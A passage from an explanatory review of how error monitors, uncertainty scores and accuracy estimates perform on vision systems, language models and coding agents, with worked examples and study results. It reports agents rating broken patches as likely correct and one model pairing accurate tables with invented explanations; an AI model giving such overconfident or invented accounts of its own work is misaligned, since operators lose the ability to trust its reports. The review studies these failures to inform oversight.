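| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

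Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41%. Residual hazard fell by almost half, from 20.2% to 10.5%, mainly because the system accepted far fewer images. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The OMS monitor alone lowered that rate to 18.1% while rejecting about a quarter as many images.

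Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are complementary because their combined safety gain, 9.7%, comes close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7%. Three monitors with the same individual rates that caught errors independently would together reach about 10.2%. The monitors do catch different errors, but they overlap about as much as independent monitors would.

The ODD monitor's effect on availability needs careful interpretation. The specification requires it to reject an output when the aircraft is outside the permitted approach, even if the model has found the runway. An auditor might record that rejection as correct enforcement of the rule, but the pilot would still lose a usable answer.

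The researchers then added brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise to the test images, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. The table compares how often the other two monitors rejected wrong and right outputs in some of these conditions, calculated from the published results.

| Images | Model's error rate | OOD monitor: wrong outputs rejected | OOD monitor: right outputs rejected | OMS monitor: wrong outputs rejected | OMS monitor: right outputs rejected |
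|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | over 99% | 12% | 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The OOD monitor rejected at least 98% of images in 7 of the 15 corrupted sets, which eliminated nearly all the errors but also nearly all the correct answers. Within any one condition, it rejected right and wrong outputs at similar rates, so it could filter out whole conditions but could hardly detect individual errors. With medium frosted blur, however, the model's error rate nearly doubled, while the monitor rejected about as many images as in ordinary conditions.

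The OMS monitor was useful on ordinary and foggy images but did worse than chance on noisy ones. This is likely because it checks the internal values behind each runway the model detects, so it may have nothing to check if noise makes the model miss the runway.

Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for rare corruptions and recommend filtering out clearly unusual images before applying the OMS monitor. But they judge that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

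### A monitor that reads internal features

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to make a landing monitor's decisions explainable. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. The researchers trained a vision transformer to locate the four corners of a runway, then broke its internal values into 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms.

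They classed an atom as "content" if it appeared about equally often in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps, and as "style" if it appeared mostly in one or two. The content atoms they displayed responded to runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon, while the style atoms responded to textures and rendering artefacts. The part of the model that produces the answer placed 82% of its weight on content atoms.

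Their monitor treats an image as unsuitable by default, and each relevant atom it finds can only raise the estimated chance that the image is suitable. With 34 of the 512 atoms, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those 34 were content atoms. An engineer could inspect the list and see, for example, that the model had found no runway markings in an image.

The 0.96 measures how well the monitor detects that the runway is missing, not how well it finds wrong outputs, because the unsuitable images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. Valentin and colleagues call their method out-of-model-scope monitoring, but they mean that the model lacks the features it needs, not that its answer is wrong.

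According to the paper, errors of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The model's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean was 4.4, so many test images with a visible runway had errors that large, yet the test labelled all of them suitable. The content share also failed to distinguish this model from a less accurate one. A version trained from scratch had a median error of 3.2 pixels but placed 80% of its weight on content atoms, almost the same as the better model.

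### Labels, artificial faults and mixed inputs

Each of these results depends on what the testers counted as an error. Dario and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. Many applications use 50%, which would turn some of the model's errors into correct answers and some of the monitors' justified rejections into false alarms. Similarly, a classifier that names the lamp in a photograph labelled "desk" has made an error in the benchmark but perhaps not in use.

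With artificial faults, testers know exactly what they changed, but noise added evenly to a synthetic picture may not resemble a failing camera, and a detector may respond to side effects of the software. The runway data did not record weather or lighting, so the ODD monitor could not check either, though both matter to a pilot. The researchers also left out the collection's real landing footage. Their results support comparisons between monitors on those images more than predictions of how they would perform on an aircraft.

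*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that current measures largely treat errors on familiar inputs and the detection of unusual inputs as separate problems, although a deployed system faces both. Even Jaeger and colleagues exclude errors on familiar images when they score performance on new classes, to keep the focus on novelty. An operator who received both kinds of error together would need to know how common each was before applying the published figures.

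### Choosing a threshold without knowing the fault

AUROC and AURC both summarize performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Guérin and colleagues set most of their monitors to the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are justified. They left how to find a good threshold for later work.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors on nine kinds of fault or novelty. For each fault, they tuned every monitor's threshold on four sets of labelled data: familiar images alone, and familiar images with that fault, with the other eight, or with all nine. They then tested the monitors on new images with that fault.

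Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained familiar images and the same fault used in the test. Adding other faults made them worse. An operator who doesn't know what will go wrong can't tune them this way, and Dang and colleagues warn that earlier published results may have relied on knowing the fault in advance. Without that knowledge, they advise tuning on familiar images alone.

The measure used for tuning also matters. In 116 of 864 trials, tuning for the best F1 score made the monitor reject every test image. This can happen when most outputs in the tuning data are wrong. If 80% are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything catches every error, and 80% of its rejections are correct, which gives an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1.

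A monitor can be scored by the geometric mean of the share of errors it rejects and the share of correct outputs it accepts. A monitor that rejects everything then scores zero, because it accepts no correct outputs. Thresholds tuned with this score balanced the two rates better than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs, which ignores how many errors get through. But the geometric mean gives both rates equal importance. Under the weld competition's penalties, passing a defective weld is 150 times as bad as sending a sound one to the operator, so a factory would need a much more cautious threshold.

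## Tests of the signals when conditions change

A deferral threshold that a hospital sets using its own scans may work worse at another hospital, or at the same one after a change of scanner. Researchers call such a difference between the original data and the data encountered in use "distribution shift". In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) wrote that they knew of no rigorous large-scale comparison of the many existing uncertainty methods under shift. They ran one on classification problems, measuring accuracy and calibration. Later researchers cite their study as evidence that many uncertainty measures get worse as conditions change.

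### The gap between real and ideal deferral

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis, compares real deferral rules with an ideal one that defers every wrong output before any right one. If a component is right on a share a of its outputs and the system accepts a share c, the ideal accuracy among accepted outputs is:

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. In the earlier example, 950 of 1,000 decisions were right, and the signal passed 900, including 20 errors. An ideal rule would have passed 900 right decisions, so the gap is 2.2 percentage points. Averaging the gap over every possible share of accepted outputs gives a single figure for the signal.

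Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap to five causes:

- Some inputs are too ambiguous for any model to answer reliably.
- The model is weaker than the best possible one.
- The score puts outputs in the wrong order.
- The test sample is small, so the threshold and the accuracy are only estimates.
- Training was imperfect, or conditions have changed.

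The five causes overlap, so an engineer can't divide the gap into a share for each. For example, an error counts under two causes if a better model would have avoided it and a better score would have deferred it. The list is still useful for choosing a remedy. For a small network that sorts pictures into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut calibration error from 14.2% to 0.8% but cut the average deferral gap only from 8.6 points to 8.5. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap to 6.5 points.

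Changed conditions widened the gap much more than calibration narrowed it. In a test on images from 10 categories, the average gap rose from about 0.4 points on clean images to about 10.6 at the strongest of five corruption levels. The gap also widened for a cancer-detection model when the tissue slides came from a different hospital system. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstaining no longer separates easy inputs from hard ones under such shifts.

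Part of this widening would occur even if the signal ranked outputs as well as before. A signal that ranks at random has an average gap of −a ln a, where a is the model's accuracy. That is 4.9 points at 95% accuracy and 30.6 points at 60%. The gap therefore tends to grow as the model makes more errors, which matters to an operator but doesn't show how much the ranking itself deteriorated.

### When a signal still ranks errors but deferral helps little

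In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) reports ranking and deferral separately. The model labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. Its overlap score is twice the number of correctly labelled vessel pixels, divided by the number of pixels it labelled as vessel plus the number of true vessel pixels, so 1 is perfect. The deferral rule sends the most uncertain pixels in each photograph to a person.

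| Noise and blur added | Overlap score | AUROC of uncertainty for finding errors | Fall in error rate after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong, with lower resolution | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

The last column compares the error rate among accepted pixels with that among all pixels. Under strong shift, the overlap score fell sharply, but the ranking score stayed well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

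AUROC can stay the same while deferral becomes nearly useless, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. Suppose a signal flags 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.65 if the signal has only two values, flagged and not flagged. The table shows how this signal would perform on 1,000 outputs before and after a severe change.

| | 50 outputs wrong | 800 outputs wrong |
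|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 20 | 320 |
| Right outputs flagged | 95 | 20 |
| Outputs passed | 885 | 660 |
| Errors among those passed | 30 (3.4%) | 480 (73%) |

In the second case, nearly all the flagged outputs are wrong, but so are most of the outputs that pass. Even a perfect signal would have to defer 800 of the 1,000 outputs to remove the errors, so the component would hardly be worth running.

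Maganti attributes the weak deferral under strong shift to most pixels being wrong, but the overlap score doesn't establish that. If 100 of 1,000 pixels show vessels, a model that finds only 10 of them and marks nothing else gets 90 pixels wrong, while a model that marks every pixel as vessel gets 900 wrong, yet both score 0.18.

The deferral result is more informative. If the rule deferred a quarter of the pixels, as in the paper's main test, the error rate could fall by 25% only if at most 57% of all pixels were wrong. Reaching that limit would require every deferred pixel to be an error, which is unlikely given an AUROC of 0.655.

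Deferral also helped least under mild shift, when the model was much more accurate than under strong shift. At the same deferral rate, the rule would have caught about 59% of errors on unaltered photographs, 31% under mild shift and 44% under strong shift, compared with 25% if pixels were deferred at random. Under mild shift, the top-ranked pixels contained few more errors than a random selection would, and an operator would discover this only by testing the threshold in use.

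The signal held up better on real photographs from elsewhere. On two other retinal datasets, one of them from children, the overlap score fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, while the AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. These small declines do not support Maganti's conclusion that the signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 in five repeated runs on the original dataset, so differences this small mean little.

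The paper recommends labelling a small sample at each new site and switching from deferring pixels to flagging whole images if the AUROC drops below about 0.70. The lowest AUROC in the five ordinary runs was close to that limit, so a small sample could easily trigger the switch by chance.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many operators have no labels at a new site, so they cannot compute an AUROC there. They can still try to estimate how often the component is right across a whole batch. As the earlier proof showed, any such estimate depends on assumptions about what changed. It may still be accurate when those assumptions roughly hold.

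In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compare several estimators and combine them in a tool called MOVAL. To see how the main estimators work, suppose a weld-inspection component has judged ten labelled photographs from the source data and ten new ones without labels.

| Component's answer | Confidence on labelled photographs | Right | Confidence on new photographs |
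|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92, 0.70 | 5 of 7 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82 |
| Defective | 0.90, 0.85, 0.68 | 3 of 3 | 0.78, 0.75, 0.66, 0.60 |

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the mean of the new confidence scores, 82.5%. On the labelled photographs, mean confidence was 89%, but the component was right on only 80%. Subtracting this 9-point gap from 82.5% gives a corrected estimate of 73.5%. Another correction is temperature scaling, with the temperature set so that mean confidence matches accuracy on the labelled photographs.

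**Average thresholded confidence** is the threshold estimator from the earlier discussion of accuracy without labels, applied to right answers instead of errors. The component got eight of the ten labelled photographs right, so the threshold is set at 0.80, which eight of their scores exceed. Six of the ten new scores are above 0.80, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. The method requires the number of scores above the threshold to match the number of right answers both before and after conditions change, but it doesn't assume that each photograph above the threshold is right.

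**Class-specific thresholds.** A component trained on many sound welds and few defective ones tends to be overconfident when it answers "sound" and underconfident when it answers "defective". A single threshold averages over the two. Separate thresholds are set so that, for each answer, the number of scores above the threshold equals the number of right answers. The threshold is 0.94 for "sound", where five of seven answers were right, and 0.65 for "defective", where all three were right. Two of the six new "sound" scores and three of the four new "defective" scores exceed their thresholds, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

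The same ten photographs have produced estimates from 50% to 82.5%. Ten is far too few for stable thresholds, and Li and colleagues suggest about 60 labelled examples per class for classification. But even with more examples, the operator has to assume that confidence relates to correctness in the new data as it did in the old.

### How accurate the estimates are

The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true scores, in percentage points. The score is accuracy for the first three tasks and overlap for the rest, where the model outlines an organ or a lesion. MOVAL's final estimate averages three methods.

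| Task and change | Average confidence | One threshold | Class-specific thresholds | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures in 10 categories, artificial corruption | 32.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Pictures in 100 categories, artificial corruption | 46.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions, seven other collections | 20.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Heart scans, artificial changes | 17.8 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
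| Heart scans, four other sites | 15.9 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Prostate scans, artificial changes | 12.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Prostate scans, five other datasets | 18.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, artificial changes | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, 12 other scanners | 51.8 | 40.5 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Uncorrected average confidence was consistently too high, which is more dangerous for an operator than being too low. The corrected methods were much more accurate, often within a few points of the true value.

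The brain scans are the exception, and they show why a good result on artificial changes is weak evidence about a new hospital. MOVAL was off by 2.1 points on the artificial changes and by 25.5 on scans from other scanners. Li and colleagues made the artificial versions by altering the same labelled scans they used to fit the estimator, so those tests kept the original patients and scanner. Their average error of 7.7 points for three-dimensional scans is unrepresentative, because three of the four tests had errors of about 2 points and the fourth had an error of 25.5. They also chose different combinations of methods for different tasks, which may make the results look better than an operator could achieve at a new site without knowing which combination would do best there.

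The estimates can also fail when class frequencies change. When the 10-class test contained only the two classes that were rarest in training, class-specific methods reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still too large to guide a decision.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in equipment and procedure, and advise users to make sure that labelling standards and patient populations stay the same. They recommend manual review or more labels if the estimate falls below the acceptable level, if different confidence scores give very different estimates, or if the mix of predicted classes changes substantially.

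*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also finds that confidence-based estimates understate the true error rate under shift. It proposes comparing the detector's outputs with the class proportions in the training labels. In the weld example, suppose 10% of the training welds were defective and the component now labels 30% of welds defective. If the true proportion is still 10%, at least 20% of its answers must be wrong.

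This approach gave more accurate estimates than existing methods on measured radar data, but it cannot detect errors that cancel out. If a component calls 50 sound welds defective and 50 defective welds sound, the proportion of welds called defective stays the same, so the approach misses all 100 errors.

### Warning about a batch and judging one decision

An estimate for a whole batch can be accurate even when the signal provides almost no information about individual cases. Suppose confidence varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and oil on the lens lowers the average by 0.02, a fifth of that standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, using one score to tell whether a photograph was taken before or after the change gives an AUROC of only about 0.56.

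The average over 1,000 independent photographs varies far less, with a standard error of 0.10/√1,000, or about 0.003. A drop of 0.02 is more than six times that, so an operator who watches the average would almost certainly notice it. Like a SafeML alarm, this warning applies to the whole batch, not to particular welds.

A signal might also rank the errors within a batch well while its average stays the same, because some scores rise as others fall. An operator who wants warning of both individual errors and gradual decline has to test for both, since a small error in estimated accuracy doesn't show that the signal ranks well, nor does a high AUROC show that the operator will notice a decline.

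### False alarms

An alarm can correctly detect that conditions have changed even when the change does little harm. Slavutsky and Blei give an example that can be adapted to welds. Suppose a component must classify seams as defective if they are narrower than 5 millimetres and sound if they are wider. If all its training seams were between 4 and 6 millimetres wide, new seams of 2 or 8 millimetres would look unfamiliar but be easy to classify, because they are far from the boundary. If the training seams were all below 3 or above 7 millimetres, new seams near 5 would also look unfamiliar, and the component would have learned little about where the boundary lies. A distance measure could raise the same alarm in both cases, but only the second is likely to increase errors.

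In the runway tests, one monitor rejected nearly every slightly noisy image, although the model was still right on about two-thirds of them.

Averages can also cause false alarms. The standard error above assumes that the photographs are independent, but those taken in the same hour share the same lamp, material and camera position. If 1,000 photographs came from ten production runs, and the scores within each run were nearly identical, the standard error would be about 0.03. A drop of 0.02 would then be ordinary variation, but a monitor based on that assumption of independence would flag it as near-certain evidence of a fault. With 100,000 independent photographs, even a harmless drop of 0.002 would be more than six standard errors, so the alarm should depend on the size of the likely effect as well as on statistical certainty.

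Accuracy estimates can raise false alarms or miss failures when a model's true accuracy is close to the required minimum. If a clinic requires 85% accuracy from its skin-lesion model, a 4-point error in the estimate could halt a model that is 88% accurate or keep one that is 82% accurate in use. Labelling a random sample can settle many such cases. At a true accuracy of 80%, an estimate from about 70 labelled cases has an average error of 4 points, roughly the same as MOVAL's on skin lesions, and requires no assumption about how conditions have changed.

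## Tests on language models and agents

A weld classifier chooses from a short list of answers, but a language model writes free text, so several of the earlier signals are hard to apply. Suppose an operator asks a maintenance assistant which shielding gas a welding procedure requires. "Argon" and "The shielding gas is argon" make the same claim, but the model divides its probability among these and many other wordings, so any one of them may get a low probability even if the model assigns a high probability to the claim overall. A model trained to predict text can also assign a high probability to a common misconception, so a high probability doesn't prove that an answer is true.

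### Token probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the text before that token. Suppose "Argon" is one token with a probability of 50%, and the five tokens of "The shielding gas is argon" have probabilities of 40%, 90%, 90%, 95% and 90%. The longer answer then has a probability of 28%, although it names the same gas.

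Length alone lowers the score. An answer of 20 tokens at 95% each has a probability of 36%, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.6%. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the longer answer 77% and leaves "Argon" at 50%. This reverses the ranking of two answers that are either both right or both wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the general problem as mixing variation in wording with real uncertainty about meaning.

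### Semantic entropy with five answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated answers can differ. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods in the review, needs only the sampled answers, not access to the model itself.

Semantic entropy turns this agreement into a number. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in 2024 as a way to detect invented answers. Suppose the assistant gives these five answers about the shielding gas:

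1. Argon.
2. It's argon.
3. The shielding gas is argon.
4. Carbon dioxide.
5. The procedure calls for CO₂.

A second model compares the answers in pairs and checks whether each one entails the other. If the entailment holds in both directions, the two answers go into the same group. Here that produces a group of three for argon and a group of two for carbon dioxide, with shares of 60% and 40%. The entropy of the groups is:

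−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

If the method treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It would still be 2.32 bits if all five answers named argon in different words, but the semantic entropy would then be 0.

Five samples give a coarse signal. They can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so semantic entropy calculated from their counts can take only seven values, and many thresholds between 0 and 2.32 bits have the same effect. Five samples can also miss uncertainty. If the model names a different gas 10% of the time, there is still a 59% chance that all five answers name the usual one.

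The entailment test can classify answers that agree as different. "Pure argon at 15 litres a minute" entails "argon", but "argon" doesn't entail the flow rate. A strict two-way test puts these answers in separate groups, so a model that varies the amount of detail will look less certain than it is.

### Ambiguous questions and repeated mistakes

Agreement between answers is also a poor guide when the question is ambiguous. Suppose the operator asks which gas is used on line 3, where one station uses argon and another uses carbon dioxide. The five answers above would all be defensible, yet their semantic entropy would still be 0.97 bits. The score alone doesn't show the operator that the question needs to specify a station.

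Repeated mistakes are more dangerous because they produce no warning. If the factory switched from argon to carbon dioxide last year and the model has only the older manual, it may answer "argon" all five times, giving a semantic entropy of 0 for a wrong answer. Ensembles of separately trained networks can also share a mistake, but repeated sampling is a weaker check because every answer comes from a single model. Collecting 50 answers instead of five would better estimate the model's consistency but would not correct its outdated information.

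### Confidence that the model states

The simplest signal to obtain is a confidence rating that the model writes next to its answer. Testers ask for a number between 0 and 100 and compare it with the results.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models by the Brier score, where lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, so an operator would do better to ignore Flash-Lite's confidence than to use it. Flash-Lite also scored worse than models from the older 2.5 generation. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high.

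The benchmark's Brier scores don't fully support the conclusion that larger models are better calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Larger models may score well partly because they get more answers right.

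On questions that nobody could know the answer to, the strongest models tended to state 25% confidence, which the benchmark uses for "I don't know", even though their guesses were right much more often. This is safer than overconfidence, but an operator who deferred every answer at 25% would discard many correct guesses.

A model's stated confidence can be accurate on one task and misleading on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested recent models on reading values from pictures of charts and tables, with 102 answers per model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, stated confidence averaged 97.9% and accuracy was 97.1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence averaged 97.8% but accuracy was 84.3%. For Anthropic's Fable 5, stated confidence averaged only 89.3% and accuracy was 97.1%.

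Sánchez also gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions that required combining facts from several files. GPT-5.6-sol again stated about 98% confidence, but here it was right only about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the folder contained only the relevant files. The grader accepted any answer that contained the expected one, and Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions were sensitive to that rule.

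### A warning from the search itself

In a harder version of the same study's test, Sánchez hid the relevant files among irrelevant ones and limited how much each model could search. A model that reached the limit had to answer with what it had found. Whether a model reached the limit is a signal that doesn't depend on its own assessment of its answer. The table, calculated from the published percentages, compares these forced answers with those given before reaching the limit.

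| Model | Forced answers that were wrong | Free answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 14 of 25 | 12 of 98 |
| Fable 5 | 19 of 67 | 7 of 54 |

An operator who checked only GPT-5.6-sol's forced answers would review 20% of its output and find 54% of its errors. With Fable 5, the operator would have to review more than half of the answers but would catch most of the errors.

The rule would have been almost useless for the other four models, which rarely or never reached the search limit. They answered freely and were wrong 20% to 33% of the time. Whether a search reached the limit is informative only if the model keeps searching when it hasn't found enough.

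### Support from retrieved documents

Many assistants search documents before answering. A document-support score measures how much of the answer those documents back up. A typical procedure splits the answer into claims, uses a second model to check whether a retrieved passage entails each one, and reports the share that pass. Three supported claims out of four give a score of 0.75.

For language models, the nearest equivalent to distance from the source data is a score for how well the supplied material supports an answer. A low score means that the answer goes beyond that material, just as a large distance means that a photograph lies outside the range of the source data. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the model could have learned it in training.

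A fully supported answer can also be wrong. If the search returns last year's welding procedure, the passage will entail "argon" and the score will be 1. In Sánchez's financial example, an associate must decide whether a fund may buy more of an investment. The answer depends on a clause in the version of the fund's rules in force on the meeting date, and on the fund's current value, which is in a separate report. Each claim could match a document even if the conclusion relies on the wrong version of the rules.

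Sánchez asks for a "receipt" for each claim, a link to the specific evidence behind it. A receipt shows the basis for a claim but not why the model made it, and people without access to the model can check it. Sánchez describes one case in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. A single score for the whole answer could hide the invented explanations, but checking each claim could separate them from the accurate numbers. One case doesn't show how often this happens. The study also leaves open whether requiring links to sources would make answers more accurate.

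### Classifiers that read internal activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, may contain information about errors that is missing from its written output. To extract this information, engineers collect activations from tasks with known outcomes and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict success from them. The probe then scores the model's activations as it works on new tasks.

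*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict success in models that write and run commands in Bash, SQL and Python. The probe reads the activations at the tokens where the model chooses its actions. Across three open-weight models (two versions of Qwen and one of DeepSeek), whose parameters anyone can download, probes and other methods that use a model's internal activity consistently predicted success better than token probabilities did. These models have at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that companies rent out.

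Like the uncertainty wrapper and the other methods that count past errors, a probe learns from labelled outcomes, so it may be unreliable on tasks that differ from its training data. A probe trained on database queries may have learned what difficult queries look like, so an operator would have to test it again before relying on it for other work.

Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular job, can also weaken the signals. As noted earlier, Xie and colleagues saw a language model's calibration worsen late in fine-tuning. But they tested it on multiple-choice questions, where the problem of different wordings doesn't arise.

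Work on images by Xie and colleagues suggests how training can also damage the ranking. They divided training pictures into those on which an early copy of the network had high confidence and those on which it had low confidence. As ordinary training continued, confidence on the second group rose until it was almost as high as on the first. Temperature scaling could do little to separate the two groups again.

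If a company fine-tunes a model on one set of questions and then uses it on another, a temperature fitted to the first set may be wrong for the second. The company would need labelled examples of the new questions to check.

### Whether agents can predict their own success

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. Its operator wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, and a confident sentence at one step is weak evidence that it will.

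Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model as the first estimated the chance of success at different stages. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. Afterwards, it could also read the finished change, called a patch. In another version, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before estimating.

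| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the task | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely ranked successes above failures. Seeing the patch seemed to make the ranking slightly worse. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. It estimated 82% after reading a plausible patch, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences between stages could be due to chance. The interval for Claude's AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the task and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

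Looking for bugs sometimes exposed a real fault. An ordinary reviewer gave one patch an 85% chance of being correct because it added a missing field to a list. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its results. Across the three models, the share of failed patches rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45% when reviewers looked for bugs.

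That improvement wouldn't make automatic acceptance safe. Of every 100 patches in the study, about 72 were broken. If an operator accepted every patch predicted to have at least a 70% chance of working, about 52 of the broken ones would get through when the prediction followed an ordinary review, and 32 when it followed a search for bugs. Even if all 28 working patches also passed, 65% of the accepted patches would be broken with the ordinary review and 54% with the bug search.

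Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for working and broken patches. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple rescaling of the ordinary estimates corrected the model's overconfidence much better, with an average calibration gap of 0.01 compared with 0.30. Like temperature scaling with two answers, it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

Agreement between models from different companies was no better as a safeguard. Before the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome in 87% of cases, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When prompted to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct in 38% of those.

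Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures don't describe the agents companies now use. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a later model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model chose 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. They excluded 13 in an audit, then asked the model to resolve the other 87. Its probabilities distinguished the conjectures it settled from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.714.

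That is higher than any figure in the table above, but mathematical research and software repair are too different for the comparison to show progress. The result is also hard to apply elsewhere because the model had already discarded everything it rated unlikely, so the test covered only the upper half of its confidence scale. Ranking might be easier with a wider mix that included hopeless problems.

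*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise asked models to predict their success on coding tasks and found that all remained at least somewhat overconfident. It cites earlier work on multiple-choice questions in which models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. This would help explain a low AUROC, since an estimate that hardly changes between easy and hard tasks can't rank them well.

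### How uncertainty builds up over a task

Small risks accumulate over many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A record of 98% confidence at every step would look reassuring even though the task probably contains an error.

Multiplying the steps together isn't reliable either. An agent that runs tests may find and repair an earlier mistake, so the true chance of success could be higher than 36%. It could also be lower, because a misreading at the start can make every later step wrong. Sánchez's results show how far off such a calculation can be. When the relevant files were hidden among others, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91.7% of the time on questions that required two linked look-ups. At the same reliability per look-up, it should have been right about 80% of the time on questions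 that required five, but it was right only 38% of the time. There were only seven of these longer questions, each asked three times, and they may have been harder in other ways.

Asking the agent for its confidence as it works could in principle reflect both recovery and accumulated errors. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the steps. Confidence fell over the task in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

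| Model | Average estimate at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

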